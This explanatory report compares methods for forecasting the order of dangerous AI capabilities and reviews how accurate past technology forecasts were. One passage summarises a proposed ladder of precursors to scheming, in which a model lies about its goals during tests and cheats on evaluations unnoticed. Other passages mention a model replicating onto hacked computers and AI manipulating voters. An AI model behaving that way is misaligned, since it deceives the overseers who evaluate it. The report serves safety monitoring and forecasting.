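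The calculation treats each capability as an event that has no effect on the others until models meet its threshold. Real capabilities develop gradually and can affect one another much earlier. For example, partial research automation could make replication arrive sooner, and even change which threshold models meet first. Constant rates also poorly describe technologies that improve steadily, because they give a capability that has not yet arrived the same chance of arriving in the next year after ten years of progress as after one.

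A matrix describes effects only in pairs, which also causes a problem for capabilities that require several skills together. Panula-Ontto gives an example in which three causes together raise the probability of an event to 99%, while any two raise it only to 12.5%. The standard odds calculation gives 66% when all three causes are present. Autonomous replication is similar because it requires four abilities at once. A matrix that lists these abilities as separate events would probably give too low a probability of replication once a model had all four.

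### What the main variants can say about time

Researchers noticed early that the standard method handled the order of events badly. In 1972, Amara's *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis* offered what its subtitle calls a calculus for sequence-dependent events. But many of the better-known variants describe only which events have happened by the end of a period.

In SMIC, a method Duperrin and Godet introduced in 1974, experts estimate how likely each event is if another happens and if it doesn't. The method then adjusts their estimates as little as possible to make them consistent with the laws of probability, and ranks every combination of events by likelihood. Panula-Ontto reports that its developers advised using no more than six events. The five AI capabilities are within that limit and give 32 combinations of met and unmet thresholds. But SMIC gives a single probability to the combination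 in which models meet all five thresholds, whichever of the 120 possible orders they meet them in.

Murray Turoff's 1972 version produces a sequence that runs from the most certain event to the least certain, which need not match the order in time. The program first sets the event whose probability is closest to 0 or 100% as happening or not happening, then recalculates the other probabilities and repeats. *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, by Turoff and Bañuls, gives an example about software projects. In one simulation, the program determines at step 8 that maintenance costs will exceed the estimates, which the model treats as an outcome at the end of the project. It doesn't determine until step 14 that the organisation will buy and modify an existing software package, which happens during the project.

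*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) reports that the first generation of scenario planners at Shell, SRI International and GBN firmly opposed attaching probabilities to scenarios. Cross-impact balances, a more recent method, also avoids probabilities. Experts rate how strongly each possible development supports or opposes every other, typically from −3 to 3. A program then searches for combinations in which every chosen development has at least as much support from the rest as any alternative to it. These combinations are internally consistent, but they do not show how the world would reach them or how likely they are.

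In *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) object to using such methods for serious risks. They describe a published example in which only three of 324 combinations were consistent, and they construct others in which none are. An analyst who studies only the consistent combinations may leave out unlikely but disastrous ones and so underestimate the total risk. Salo and colleagues accept that analysts can compensate by adding dangerous scenarios, but argue that without probabilities nobody can check whether they have added enough. A planner also couldn't tell from a list of consistent futures whether an order is likely enough to prepare for.

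Panula-Ontto's AXIOM keeps probabilities and lets analysts assign events to numbered time steps. The program evaluates events in earlier steps first and uses a random order within each step. This works for the policy and its results, because the analyst already knows that the policy comes first. It doesn't help when the order of two capabilities is unknown. The analyst must either assume an order, such as replication in step 1 and research automation in step 2, or place both in the same step, where the program orders them randomly.

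Other variants simulate change over time. Gordon mentions a version that John Stover combined with a simulation of Uruguay's economy in 1975, and Interax, a simulation method that Selwyn Enzer developed in 1980 using cross-impact ideas. Schindler describes KSIM, which Julius Kane introduced in 1972. KSIM replaces events with trends and expresses each trend as a fraction of its maximum. At each small time step, the current level of each trend pushes the others up or down. The effects on a trend fade as it approaches its minimum or maximum.

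A forecaster could treat each AI capability as a trend, set a threshold such as 0.8, and note the order in which the trends cross it. KSIM suits capabilities that grow gradually, and it can model how partial research automation speeds up the others. But the same inputs always produce the same curves, so the result is a single order with no probability attached. To see how easily that order changes, the forecaster would have to repeat the calculation with many different starting levels and effects, which are all judgements.

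Salo and colleagues propose a probabilistic method that measures each cross-impact by how many times more likely one event becomes when another is known to happen. In the two-capability example, research automation raises the probability of replication from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. Replication raises the probability of research automation from 40% to 64%, also a factor of 1.6. The two factors are always equal, so they cannot show which event came first or which caused the other. The method also calculates the lowest and highest risk that fit the experts' answers, instead of a single figure. The same approach to the order of replication and research automation would report the full range of 18% to 50%.

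Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, developed this approach further and applied it to the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces. They confirm that their factors do not refer to the sequence of events. But their method allows each uncertainty to have several possible outcomes, which can be dates. Experts can estimate the probability that replication happens in 2027, in 2028 or later, instead of asking whether it happens by 2028.

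Suppose those probabilities are 30%, 30% and 40% for replication, and 20%, 30% and 50% for research automation. If the two dates were independent, there would be a 39% chance that replication comes first, a 26% chance that research automation comes first, a 15% chance that both arrive in the same year, and a 20% chance that both come after 2028. Only the last two outcomes, which total 35%, leave the order open. Shorter periods and a longer horizon would reduce that share, and cross-impact factors could replace the assumption of independence.

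This requires many more estimates. With six possible periods for each of the five capabilities, there are 7,776 combinations of dates and 360 factors to estimate. Roponen and Salo designed their method to cope with many outcomes and with estimates that contradict one another, so the calculation should be manageable. Making the estimates is harder, because an expert would have to say, for example, how much more likely replication in 2029 becomes if research automation arrives in 2028. That already requires a detailed view of how one capability leads to the other.

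## How does a dependency roadmap yield an order?

To build a dependency map, experts only have to judge which capabilities depend on which others, not how strongly each affects every other, as they would for a cross-impact matrix. A forecaster can then rule out every order in which a capability appears before one it depends on, which often eliminates most of the possible orders. The map seldom settles which of two dangerous capabilities will appear first, because each usually has its own prerequisites and the map doesn't show which of those will be met sooner.

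### From a map to a list of orders

Analysts start with the capability they are worried about and work backwards. They list what a system would need to have it, do the same for each item on the list, and stop when they reach abilities they can already test for. Then they draw an arrow from each requirement to whatever needs it. Chip makers followed dated roadmaps of this kind for decades, using them partly as forecasts and partly as shared plans.

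A simplified roadmap could contain five capabilities. Autonomous replication (R) needs the ability to carry out long computer tasks without help (X) and the ability to obtain computing power (Y). AI research automation (A) also needs X, and it needs the ability to choose worthwhile experiments (Z).

Five items can arrive in 120 orders. On this map, either R or A must come last, since every other item has to arrive before one of them. If A is last, the other four items have 24 possible orders, and R comes after both X and Y in a third of those, or 8. If R is last, the same reasoning gives another 8. The map therefore allows 16 of the 120 orders.

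Replication comes before research automation in 8 of those 16 orders. The forecaster has eliminated 87% of the possible orders but still can't tell the order of the two capabilities that mattered. The map fixes the order of four of the ten pairs (X before R, Y before R, X before A, and Z before A), but not the order of R and A.

Further information about the requirements helps only a little, as the next table shows.

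| What the forecaster learns | Orders still allowed | Orders with R before A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| Y will arrive before Z | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| X and Y have arrived; Z, R and A have not | 3 | 2 (67%) |
| X, Y and Z have arrived; R and A have not | 2 | 1 (50%) |

The percentages treat all the allowed orders as equally likely. That is only a convention, because the map itself contains no probabilities.

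Dates make the map more informative. A capability becomes possible when the last of its requirements arrives, so

earliest date of R = the later of the dates of X and Y.

Suppose a forecaster expects X in 2027, Y in 2029 and Z in 2028. Research automation then becomes possible in 2028 and replication in 2029. The forecast that research automation comes first depends on AI learning to choose experiments (Z) before it learns to obtain computing power (Y). Stating the forecast this way is more useful because evaluators can test for both abilities now.

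But if X doesn't arrive until 2030, replication and research automation become possible at the same time, and the map can't put them in order. This is a serious problem if the hardest requirement is the one they share. The ability to complete long computer tasks may well be such a requirement, since cyberattack depends on it too.

### Needing all of these, or any one of these

When several arrows on a roadmap point to a capability, they can mean that it needs all of the earlier items or that any one of them is enough. Switching between these two readings can reverse the predicted order.

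In the example, X arrives in 2027, Y in 2029 and Z in 2028. But a system without computing power of its own might be able to break into other people's computers instead (W). Replication would then need X and either Y or W. If AI gains W in 2027, replication becomes possible then, a year before research automation. The forecaster would have all three dates right but the order wrong, because the roadmap left out the route through W.

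Real replication has such routes. In Palisade Research's experiment, a model ran its copies on hacked computers, so it didn't need to rent any. RepliBench requires a system to obtain its own weights, which takes no skill if the developer has already published them.

If W is already available, replication no longer has to wait for Y, and the number of allowed orders rises from 16 to 25. Replication comes before research automation in 15 of the 25. In the nine new orders, replication comes before Y, which the original map ruled out. Any order read off a map therefore depends on nobody finding another way to reach a capability, which is hard to establish.

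### Maps built from interviews

*Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) applied the method to AI to identify "canaries", milestones that would warn of much larger changes to come. Experts first name the milestones on the way to some major event, then groups of experts draw the arrows between them. The canaries are the milestones that lead to the most others.

They chose high-level machine intelligence as the event, defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 people from universities and industry, at various career stages. Nine worked in machine learning and five in other computer science with a focus on AI. The others were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one person each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering.

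Cremer and Whittlestone asked the experts about the limits of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, including what it would never be able to do. They did not ask the experts to predict milestones, which few of them had any training to do. They then turned each limitation into a milestone, producing a list of 34 that includes grammar, common sense, causal reasoning and conscious perception.

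The two researchers drew the arrows themselves, without the groups of experts that their method calls for. One chain on their map runs from forming abstract concepts, through reasoning about things that nobody can observe directly, to reasoning about causes. Two milestones had clearly more outgoing arrows than the rest:

- **Symbol-like representations**, the ability to break down what a system perceives into separate, reusable parts. Cremer and Whittlestone thought this would support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
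- **Flexible memory**, the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. They thought this would help systems learn continually, reinterpret old data, draw analogies, and plan when rewards come long after the actions that earned them.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) added a third, "positing unobservables", which means using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions. They also broadened the definition of a canary to include bottlenecks, which are milestones that must be reached before later ones can be.

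The 2021 paper also gives a hypothetical example of how the method might warn of AI that manipulates voters. Analysts would interview people who run online political campaigns and ask what holds them back. They might say that bots are bad at conversation, so people notice them and leave. Language experts would then map the skills a better bot needs, and might choose sentiment analysis (detecting the feelings expressed in a text) as a canary.

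An arrow on the 2020 map means only that progress on one milestone makes progress on the next more likely, so the map does not strictly rule out any order. It resembles a cross-impact matrix in which the experts have marked the direction of each effect but not its size. Cremer and Whittlestone used a fuzzy cognitive map, a type of diagram that can give each arrow a strength, but they left the strengths out.

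They acknowledged the map's weaknesses, calling it far from definitive and citing an earlier survey in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible. They had kept each interviewee's wording, so several of the 34 milestones may be the same problem under different names. Machine-learning researchers may overrate the importance of their own specialities, while people from other fields may not know what current systems can do. A larger and more varied group would catch more of these errors but might never agree on one map. A good map could also help developers reach the milestones faster.

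A more important limitation for forecasting gaps is that the maps don't estimate how long any gap will be, because Cremer and Whittlestone left timescales to future work. A canary is useful only if some time passes before the milestones that follow it, and they accepted that progress after a canary might be very rapid.

### How the milestones look in 2026

Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that the only way to learn how accurate their method is would be to compare its predictions with later research. As of December 2026, AI has clearly reached several of the 34 milestones. Leading models write grammatically, follow long stories, answer questions about pictures and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Other milestones, such as conscious perception, have no agreed test.

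The canaries are hard to score because none came with a test. On the map, symbol-like representations lead to grammar and mathematical reasoning. In practice, developers trained larger models on more data, the models became good at grammar and mathematics, and researchers then looked inside them for the representations. The dependency may be real, since models may need something like these representations to do mathematics. But observers saw the later milestones first, so this canary could not have served as an early warning.

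Whether flexible memory has arrived depends on the definition. An AI agent can write notes to a file, search them later and act on what it finds, which fits the description of storing, recognising and reusing knowledge. Someone who thinks real learning has to change the model itself will disagree, because the notes don't change its weights. It is equally unclear whether solving analogies depends on flexible memory. Language models can solve them using only the text in front of them, which could count as a simple flexible memory or as a way to do without one. Models routinely infer people's intentions from a story, so the milestone of positing unobservables has probably arrived too, at least in ordinary cases.

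The sketch about voter manipulation has held up better. Its supposed bottleneck was that bots couldn't hold a conversation, and modern chatbots can. The open question now is how much such conversations change people's attitudes and behaviour, which Google DeepMind's persuasion experiments measure. The sketch had two advantages over the larger map. It concerned one narrow use of AI, and it started from an obstacle that campaigners could observe. Cremer and Whittlestone expected maps of broad, abstract events to be less reliable.

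### Watching for precursors

A dependency map can be useful for monitoring even if it is poor at prediction. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that AI developers use such maps to decide what to tell governments before releasing a model. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

Pistillo and Stix break each dangerous capability down into precursors, which they define as simpler skills necessary for the action. The idea comes from event-tree analysis, which nuclear engineers use to trace how one failure leads to another. Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, and that requires good hand-eye coordination.

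They then arrange the precursors in zones that lead up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the earliest zone, a model can reason about itself and about the possibility that people oversee it. In later zones it can reason that its goals differ from its overseers' goals, and then that it would do better if they didn't find out. After that it can lie about its goals during tests, first under ordinary oversight and then under strong oversight. At the red line, it can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing. Pistillo and Stix recommend that companies report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests reveal it.

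As with Karnofsky's limit evals, evaluators can rely on a failure more than on a pass. A model without a required skill can't replicate, but one with every skill on the list may fail to combine them, or the list may be incomplete. A warning is therefore most useful while one or two precursors are still missing. Evaluators can detect this stage by scoring models on each precursor separately, as RepliBench does.

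Companies had already drawn up partial lists of the precursors to autonomy. Pistillo and Stix compare the lists in three developers' policies and test reports up to 2024. All three include some version of acquiring resources and sustaining copies of the model. Anthropic's also includes exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people, and OpenAI's includes self-improvement.

If these lists were strict requirements, some of this report's other capabilities would come before autonomous replication. Anthropic's list includes skills related to cyberattack and persuasion, and OpenAI's includes one related to AI research automation. But the companies disagreed about what belonged on the list, and a model might need only a little of each skill. Finding an unpatched flaw in a neglected server takes far less skill than the cyberattack thresholds in the companies' frameworks, so a model could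 replicate before it reached any of those thresholds. Pistillo and Stix also point out that the companies' thresholds are levels of ability, which do not necessarily depend on one another.

Their own definition is hard to satisfy as well. A thief who has stolen the key doesn't need to pick the lock.

### Multiplying the steps

Some forecasters attach a probability to each step on a map and multiply. If an outcome needs steps A, B and C, then

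P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, used this rule to estimate the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all human work, at human cost or less, by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps. The last row below combines five of them.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
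|---|---|
| Algorithms that can learn nearly any human task | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A massive increase in the production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation, delays that AI itself causes, war, pandemic or depression | 38% |

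Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for the separate steps multiply to 0.4%. They thought that a result above 10% would require estimates that feel unreasonably high. They considered their own estimates modest and uncertain, and argued that this uncertainty makes the product small.

#### Do the steps rise and fall together?

Ten independent steps with a 58% chance each also have a 0.4% chance of all succeeding. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 58%, so a forecaster who ignores correlation can be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. One reader objected that cheap AI and mass production of chips would tend to occur together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that such factors are "massively correlated" but replied that they had allowed for it. Their 46% for chips is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, and it would have been much lower otherwise.

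The reply is arithmetically correct, but people may not be able to estimate such conditional probabilities well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks they usually can't, and calls the resulting error the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His main example is a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at 2%. Trump had cleared four when Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump later won the nomination.

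Yudkowsky's explanation is that people who imagine a series of surprises change their minds less than people who live through one. Someone who had watched AI master nearly every human task at low cost would hold very different views about robots and chips from someone asked to imagine it. He adds that people tend to assign middling probabilities, so a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

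The method has defenders. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had also criticised, replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of only one likely route. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters multiplied the probabilities of steps all the time. One election and one person's recollection are too little evidence to settle whether the method is sound.

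#### Can progress on one step make up for another?

The other objection applies even if every conditional probability is correct. A commenter whom Allyn-Feuer and Sanders address as Paul compared their method to estimating the chance that the sum of five independent quantities will be above average by calculating the chance that all five will be. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or 3%, while the chance that the sum is above average is 50%. A high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had used conditional probabilities. Paul replied that this doesn't help, and he was right, because conditioning gives the correct chance that every step succeeds but doesn't show that every step must succeed for the outcome to happen.

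Their disagreement then narrowed to particular steps. Paul argued that efficient algorithms reduce the need for chips, and that a powerful enough AI could manage with existing robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that existing robots could do most jobs, even with human-level AI in control. If existing robots could, companies would already be paying people abroad a dollar an hour to operate them remotely, but such arrangements are rare. This is good evidence that the robot step is necessary to replace all human labour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also said they had counted only wars and pandemics severe enough to delay the outcome beyond 2043.

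Listing many ways an event could happen can also make it look more likely than it is. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy. If six routes each have a 20% chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 74%. But if all six depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be close to 20%.

Both sides agreed that their largest disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself. If AI automates AI research, it speeds up work on algorithms, costs and robots, which are earlier steps on the map. This adds an arrow from a later step back to earlier ones, creating a loop. The map then no longer gives a simple order, because partial progress on each step brings the others forward.

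#### Which steps have events overtaken?

The forecast runs to 2043, so it could still prove correct. But progress up to December 2026 has outpaced parts of it, mostly for work done on a computer.

The clearest case is faster learning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that AI can train quickly only where a computer can simulate the task and score the result, as it can for board games. They expected most work to resemble driving, where companies had to pay for fleets of cars and human supervisors. Programming and mathematics turned out to be more like board games, because software can run tests on code and check proofs. Developers now train models on huge numbers of such problems in parallel. They still can't use that method for teaching a child to swim, an example Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed.

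The 16% figure for running costs also looks too low for desk work. It was based on a comparison with the computation a human brain performs. Paul objected in 2023 that such a comparison implies that matching human vision should take millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, yet software already matched people on a range of visual tasks. AI has since reached expert level at programming and much of mathematics, which makes the comparison harder to defend as a guide to cost.

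The algorithms step is closer to being met than it seemed in 2023, when the authors thought the necessary algorithms and data clearly did not exist. But as they defined it, the step requires AI that can learn nearly every human task, and nobody has built that yet. Cheap, capable robots are not yet available in large numbers, and shortages of chips and power still hold back AI companies. Anthropic's June 2026 data on AI research favour Paul's view that AI would speed up its own development.

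The remaining steps matter much less for dangerous capabilities than for replacing all human labour. Autonomous replication, persuasion, cyberattacks and advice on biological weapons do not require robots, and nor does most AI research.

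## How accurate were these methods in earlier technology forecasting?

People have used cross-impact matrices and technology roadmaps for decades, so the dates in most of the early forecasts have passed. Almost no one has checked these forecasts, and no published study seems to have scored one on whether it got the order of events right. The best substitute is a handful of studies that compare long lists of expert predictions with later events. In the lists that allow a rough count, the experts put most pairs of events in the right order. Their most common mistake was expecting something fairly soon that never happened.

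### Cross-impact analysis has almost no record

Gordon and Hayward tested their 1968 program on a decision the United States had already made, to deploy the Minuteman nuclear missile. They knew the outcome and supplied the probabilities themselves, so a good result could only show that they could describe the past consistently. They also ranked events by final probability to produce a possible scenario. It looked plausible, but they recognised that other scenarios were just as consistent.

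In 1994, when the method had been in use for a quarter of a century, Gordon still listed among topics for research whether conditional judgements are easier to make, or more accurate, than direct ones. A fair test would not be hard to design. One group of forecasters could estimate the probabilities of next year's events directly, another could fill in a matrix, and the organisers could score both a year later.

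Several applications had outcomes that anyone could have checked. In 1974 the French consultancy SEMA used the method to examine events that might affect air traffic at Paris up to 1990. Gordon cites the study as a sample application but gives no outcome, and no published comparison with the actual traffic has been found. The CIA applied the method to the future of Rhodesia in an analysis published in 1978, two years before the country became Zimbabwe. In 1990 a group in Geneva used it with discussion software to consider what the European car industry might be like in 2000. According to the summary Gordon quotes, the participants quickly came to understand some important issues, which is useful but doesn't show that their forecasts were accurate.

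Godet (2010), who helped develop the SMIC version of cross-impact analysis, recalls in *Future memories* that this method and similar tools began to go out of fashion in North America in the early 1970s, while they still filled academic journals. He suspects that defeat in Vietnam, despite the systems analysis behind the war, helped discredit them. If he is right, cross-impact analysis lost favour for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy.

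*How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) gives three reasons why futurists don't check their past forecasts. They often present a forecast as one possibility among many, their clients keep the results private, and the clients have acted, or failed to act, long before the forecast date. Plassard (2002) wrote in *Une approche rétrospective de la prospective* that nobody had yet reviewed France's scenario studies for errors of method or judgement.

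The most useful survey of the evidence is *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* from fp21, which promotes the use of evidence in foreign policy. Thomas Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles for it and found good evidence for trained human forecasters and statistical models. He found little evidence for "foresight" methods, in which people look for emerging trends and work through scenarios. Cross-impact analysis is often used for this kind of work. fp21 attributes the lack of evidence to the field's lack of interest in evaluating itself, and sees it as a reason to be cautious about foresight methods rather than reject them.

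Accuracy may also be the wrong test. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast succeeds if people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it. That is a fair standard for an exercise meant to broaden people's thinking. It works less well for someone deciding which safeguard to build first, because that decision is likely to be good only if the forecast order is roughly right. The Council also concedes that nobody can judge a decision without hindsight, so its standard, like accuracy, can be applied only afterward.

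### Counting pairs in a forecast from 1964

Gordon and Helmer's work from before they invented cross-impact analysis offers more to check. Their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for the RAND Corporation, and 82 responded, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered science, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel had four rounds about two months apart, typically with 14 or 15 replies per round.

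Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave each scientific breakthrough an even chance of happening, then listed the breakthroughs by median year. This list is a forecast of order, although they did not present it as one.

The predicted order could change a lot between rounds. In the second round, the median date for chemical control of hereditary defects was 1993, and the median for widespread use of personality-changing drugs was 2050. By the last round the medians were 2000 and 1983, reversing the order. Between those rounds, Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question about drugs, and the panel's membership had changed. The final order proved correct, since millions of people were taking tranquillisers long before doctors could treat an inherited disease with gene therapy.

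Repeated Delphi rounds probably help somewhat. Dalkey reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that accuracy rose from round to round where RAND could check the answers. But RAND's then-recent experiments had used easily verified information, and estimating a known fact is a different task from predicting an invention. Sackman (1974) was far more critical in *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND report. After examining about 150 studies, he concluded that the usual form of Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that its apparent consensus came from group suggestion, though he admitted that he had not proved most of the results wrong. fp21 takes a middle position, arguing that Delphi improves accuracy, but about as much as other ways of organising a group, most of which are quicker.

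#### The science panel

Gordon later reviewed the 1964 forecasts in *The Delphi Method* and counted thirteen as on target, including desalination, organ transplants, automated translation and the feasibility of controlling hereditary defects. He also named five big misses: fusion power, general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, limited weather control, a world population below six billion in 2000, and a crewed landing on Mars.

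By this report's own count, based on those verdicts, the science panel put 33 of 39 pairs of technologies in the right order, or 85%. The panel's list includes all thirteen successes and three of the misses. This gives 13 × 3 = 39 pairs whose order is clear, because the successes have happened and the misses have not. In all six errors, the panel expected one of the three missing technologies too early. For example, it dated fusion power to 1986 and the control of hereditary defects to 2000.

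The 85% figure overstates the panel's skill because it counts two successes that had already happened. Oral contraceptives had been on sale in the United States since 1960, and surgeons had successfully transplanted a kidney in 1954. Without those two, the panel had 27 of 33 pairs right, or 82%. Including very distant items would also inflate the figure. Telepathy, the last item on the list, would add thirteen correct pairs that required no expertise. Gordon was also assessing his own work, in what he called a cursory review, and he gave no arrival dates for the successes.

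#### The space panel

Space flight is a better test because the dates are public record. The table lists twelve of the space panel's events that have fairly clear outcomes, ordered by the panel's median dates.

| Predicted order | Event | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soviet rendezvous in orbit | 1967 |
| 2 | American rendezvous in orbit | 1965 |
| 3 | Soviet crew flies past the Moon | Never |
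| 4 | Global communication satellites | Early July 1969 |
| 5 | American crew flies past the Moon | 1968 |
| 6 | Crewed Moon landing and return | Late July 1969 |
| 7 | Temporary Moon base | Not yet |
| 8 | Reusable, manoeuvrable spacecraft | 1981 |
| 9 | Crewed flights past Mars and Venus | Not yet |
| 10 | Permanent Moon base | Not yet |
| 11 | Crewed landing on Mars | Not yet |
| 12 | Probe leaves the solar system | 2012 |

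Twelve events make 66 pairs. In ten of them neither event has happened, which leaves 56 to score. By this report's count, the panel ordered 44 of the 56 correctly (79%), for a Kendall's tau of 0.57 on the scored pairs. A different selection of events would change these figures somewhat.

Among the seven events that happened, the panel ordered 19 of 21 pairs correctly. Ten of its twelve ordering errors involved an event that has never happened. Some of the predicted dates were also very inaccurate. Gordon and Helmer summarised the forecasts as implying a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984.

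The errors show a weakness in ranking events by median date. A crewed flight past Mars was arguably a modest technical step beyond a Moon landing, but no government chose to pay for it. A forecaster who thinks a project will either happen by 1980 or be abandoned should report both possibilities. A list of medians gives only one date per project, so readers can't tell whether a project expected soon is certain to happen or could easily be cancelled.

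The population panel had an easier task in one respect, because population change doesn't depend on funding. The panel expected a world population of 4.3 billion in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000. The actual figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion, so the error doubled in sixteen years. In RAND's retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) notes that the panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, but the population had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020. Gordon and Helmer had pointed out at the time that the panel's forecasts were well below a simple extrapolation of past growth.

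### What larger studies found

Other researchers have scored longer lists for accuracy, but not for order. The best known list, from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*, contains 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to rate them. According to Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, the panel had eight members with experience across a range of scientific fields. In its own review of *The Year 2000*, Coefficient Giving considered Albright's method reasonable enough not to need repeating.

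The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but no more than 50% were correct in any of the other eight fields, which included health, aerospace and defence.

Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation the same deadline, so their list doesn't explicitly order them, but the scores still give some evidence about order between fields. Suppose someone picks one computing innovation and one from a field where half the forecasts came true. There is a 40% chance that only the computing innovation arrived on time (0.8 × 0.5) and a 10% chance that only the other did (0.2 × 0.5). In the remaining 50% of cases, both or neither arrived on time, so the deadline doesn't show which came first. Computing therefore came first in four out of five cases where the deadline does show the order. A forecaster in 1967 who predicted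 that computing would come first would have done well, although Kahn and Wiener had listed all 100 innovations as very likely.

Albright asks whether Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, made computing easier to predict. The idea is plausible, and Fye et al. (2013) found a similar pattern in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, which looked at nine features that might make a forecast more accurate. Forecasts about computers, and about autonomous or robotic technologies, were more accurate than the rest, but the data did not show why.

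Only two of the nine features had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts over shorter periods did better than those over longer ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Expert forecasts included the most events that eventually happened, so Fye et al. concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This is consistent with the space panel's errors, which mostly concerned whether an event would happen at all, because Fye et al. compared methods with one another, and experts can do better than other methods and still often be wrong.

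Fye et al. also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. If every date had been wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the errors would not have changed the order. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes something closer to that case, in which researchers went back to contributors to a 1969 Delphi study and found that the forecasts had been too optimistic. Neither study reports whether the dates in a single forecast tended to be wrong by similar amounts, which matters most for forecasting order.

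*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions that they would change.

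Wise found that general technical expertise had at best a weak connection with accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject had none. Sackman likewise reported considerable evidence that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers in Delphi studies. fp21 reports a similar result from more recent forecasting tournaments on world politics, in which specialists in a region were no better than other professionals at predicting events there. Choosing more distinguished experts is therefore unlikely to improve a forecast of the order in which capabilities appear by much.

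### The semiconductor roadmap

An industry can also draw up a roadmap and then try to follow it. The American chip industry published its first national roadmap in the early 1990s, and an international version later ran until 2016. The editions set out how small the features on a chip should be in each of the next fifteen years or so, and which machines and materials manufacturers would need to make them.

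The 1994 edition forecast features of 0.25 micrometres in 1998, 0.18 in 2001 and 0.13 in 2004. Leading manufacturers reached those sizes in about 1997, 1999 and 2001. The forecast dates were therefore about one, two and three years too late, because the industry took about two years over each step instead of the forecast three. The forecast order was correct, but this required no skill, since manufacturers were always going to reach 0.18 micrometres before 0.13.

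The choice of light is a more serious test. Manufacturers print circuit patterns by shining light through or off a mask, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Around 2000 they were preparing to use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The roadmap listed several possible successors. The obvious next step was 157 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nanometres, was a leading candidate to follow it. Intel and its partners had formed a consortium in 1997 to develop extreme ultraviolet machines and hoped to have them in production by the mid-2000s.

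Intel abandoned the 157-nanometre step in 2003, and the industry soon followed. Engineers had found that putting water between the lens and the silicon let them print finer patterns with the 193-nanometre light they already had. Later they split difficult patterns into several exposures. Extreme ultraviolet machines did not enter mass production until 2018 and 2019, more than ten years late, largely because nobody could make the light source bright enough.

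The expected order of the three wavelengths was right for two pairs and wrong for one, because extreme ultraviolet arrived and 157 nanometres never did. The more important error was omitting printing through water, which had not been a main candidate around 2000. The industry had also believed that much smaller features would depend on extreme ultraviolet light, but in 2018 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began producing its "7-nanometre" generation of chips without it. The later step arrived before its supposed requirement because the forecast had missed a route to it, as with the replicating AI that breaks into computers instead of renting them.

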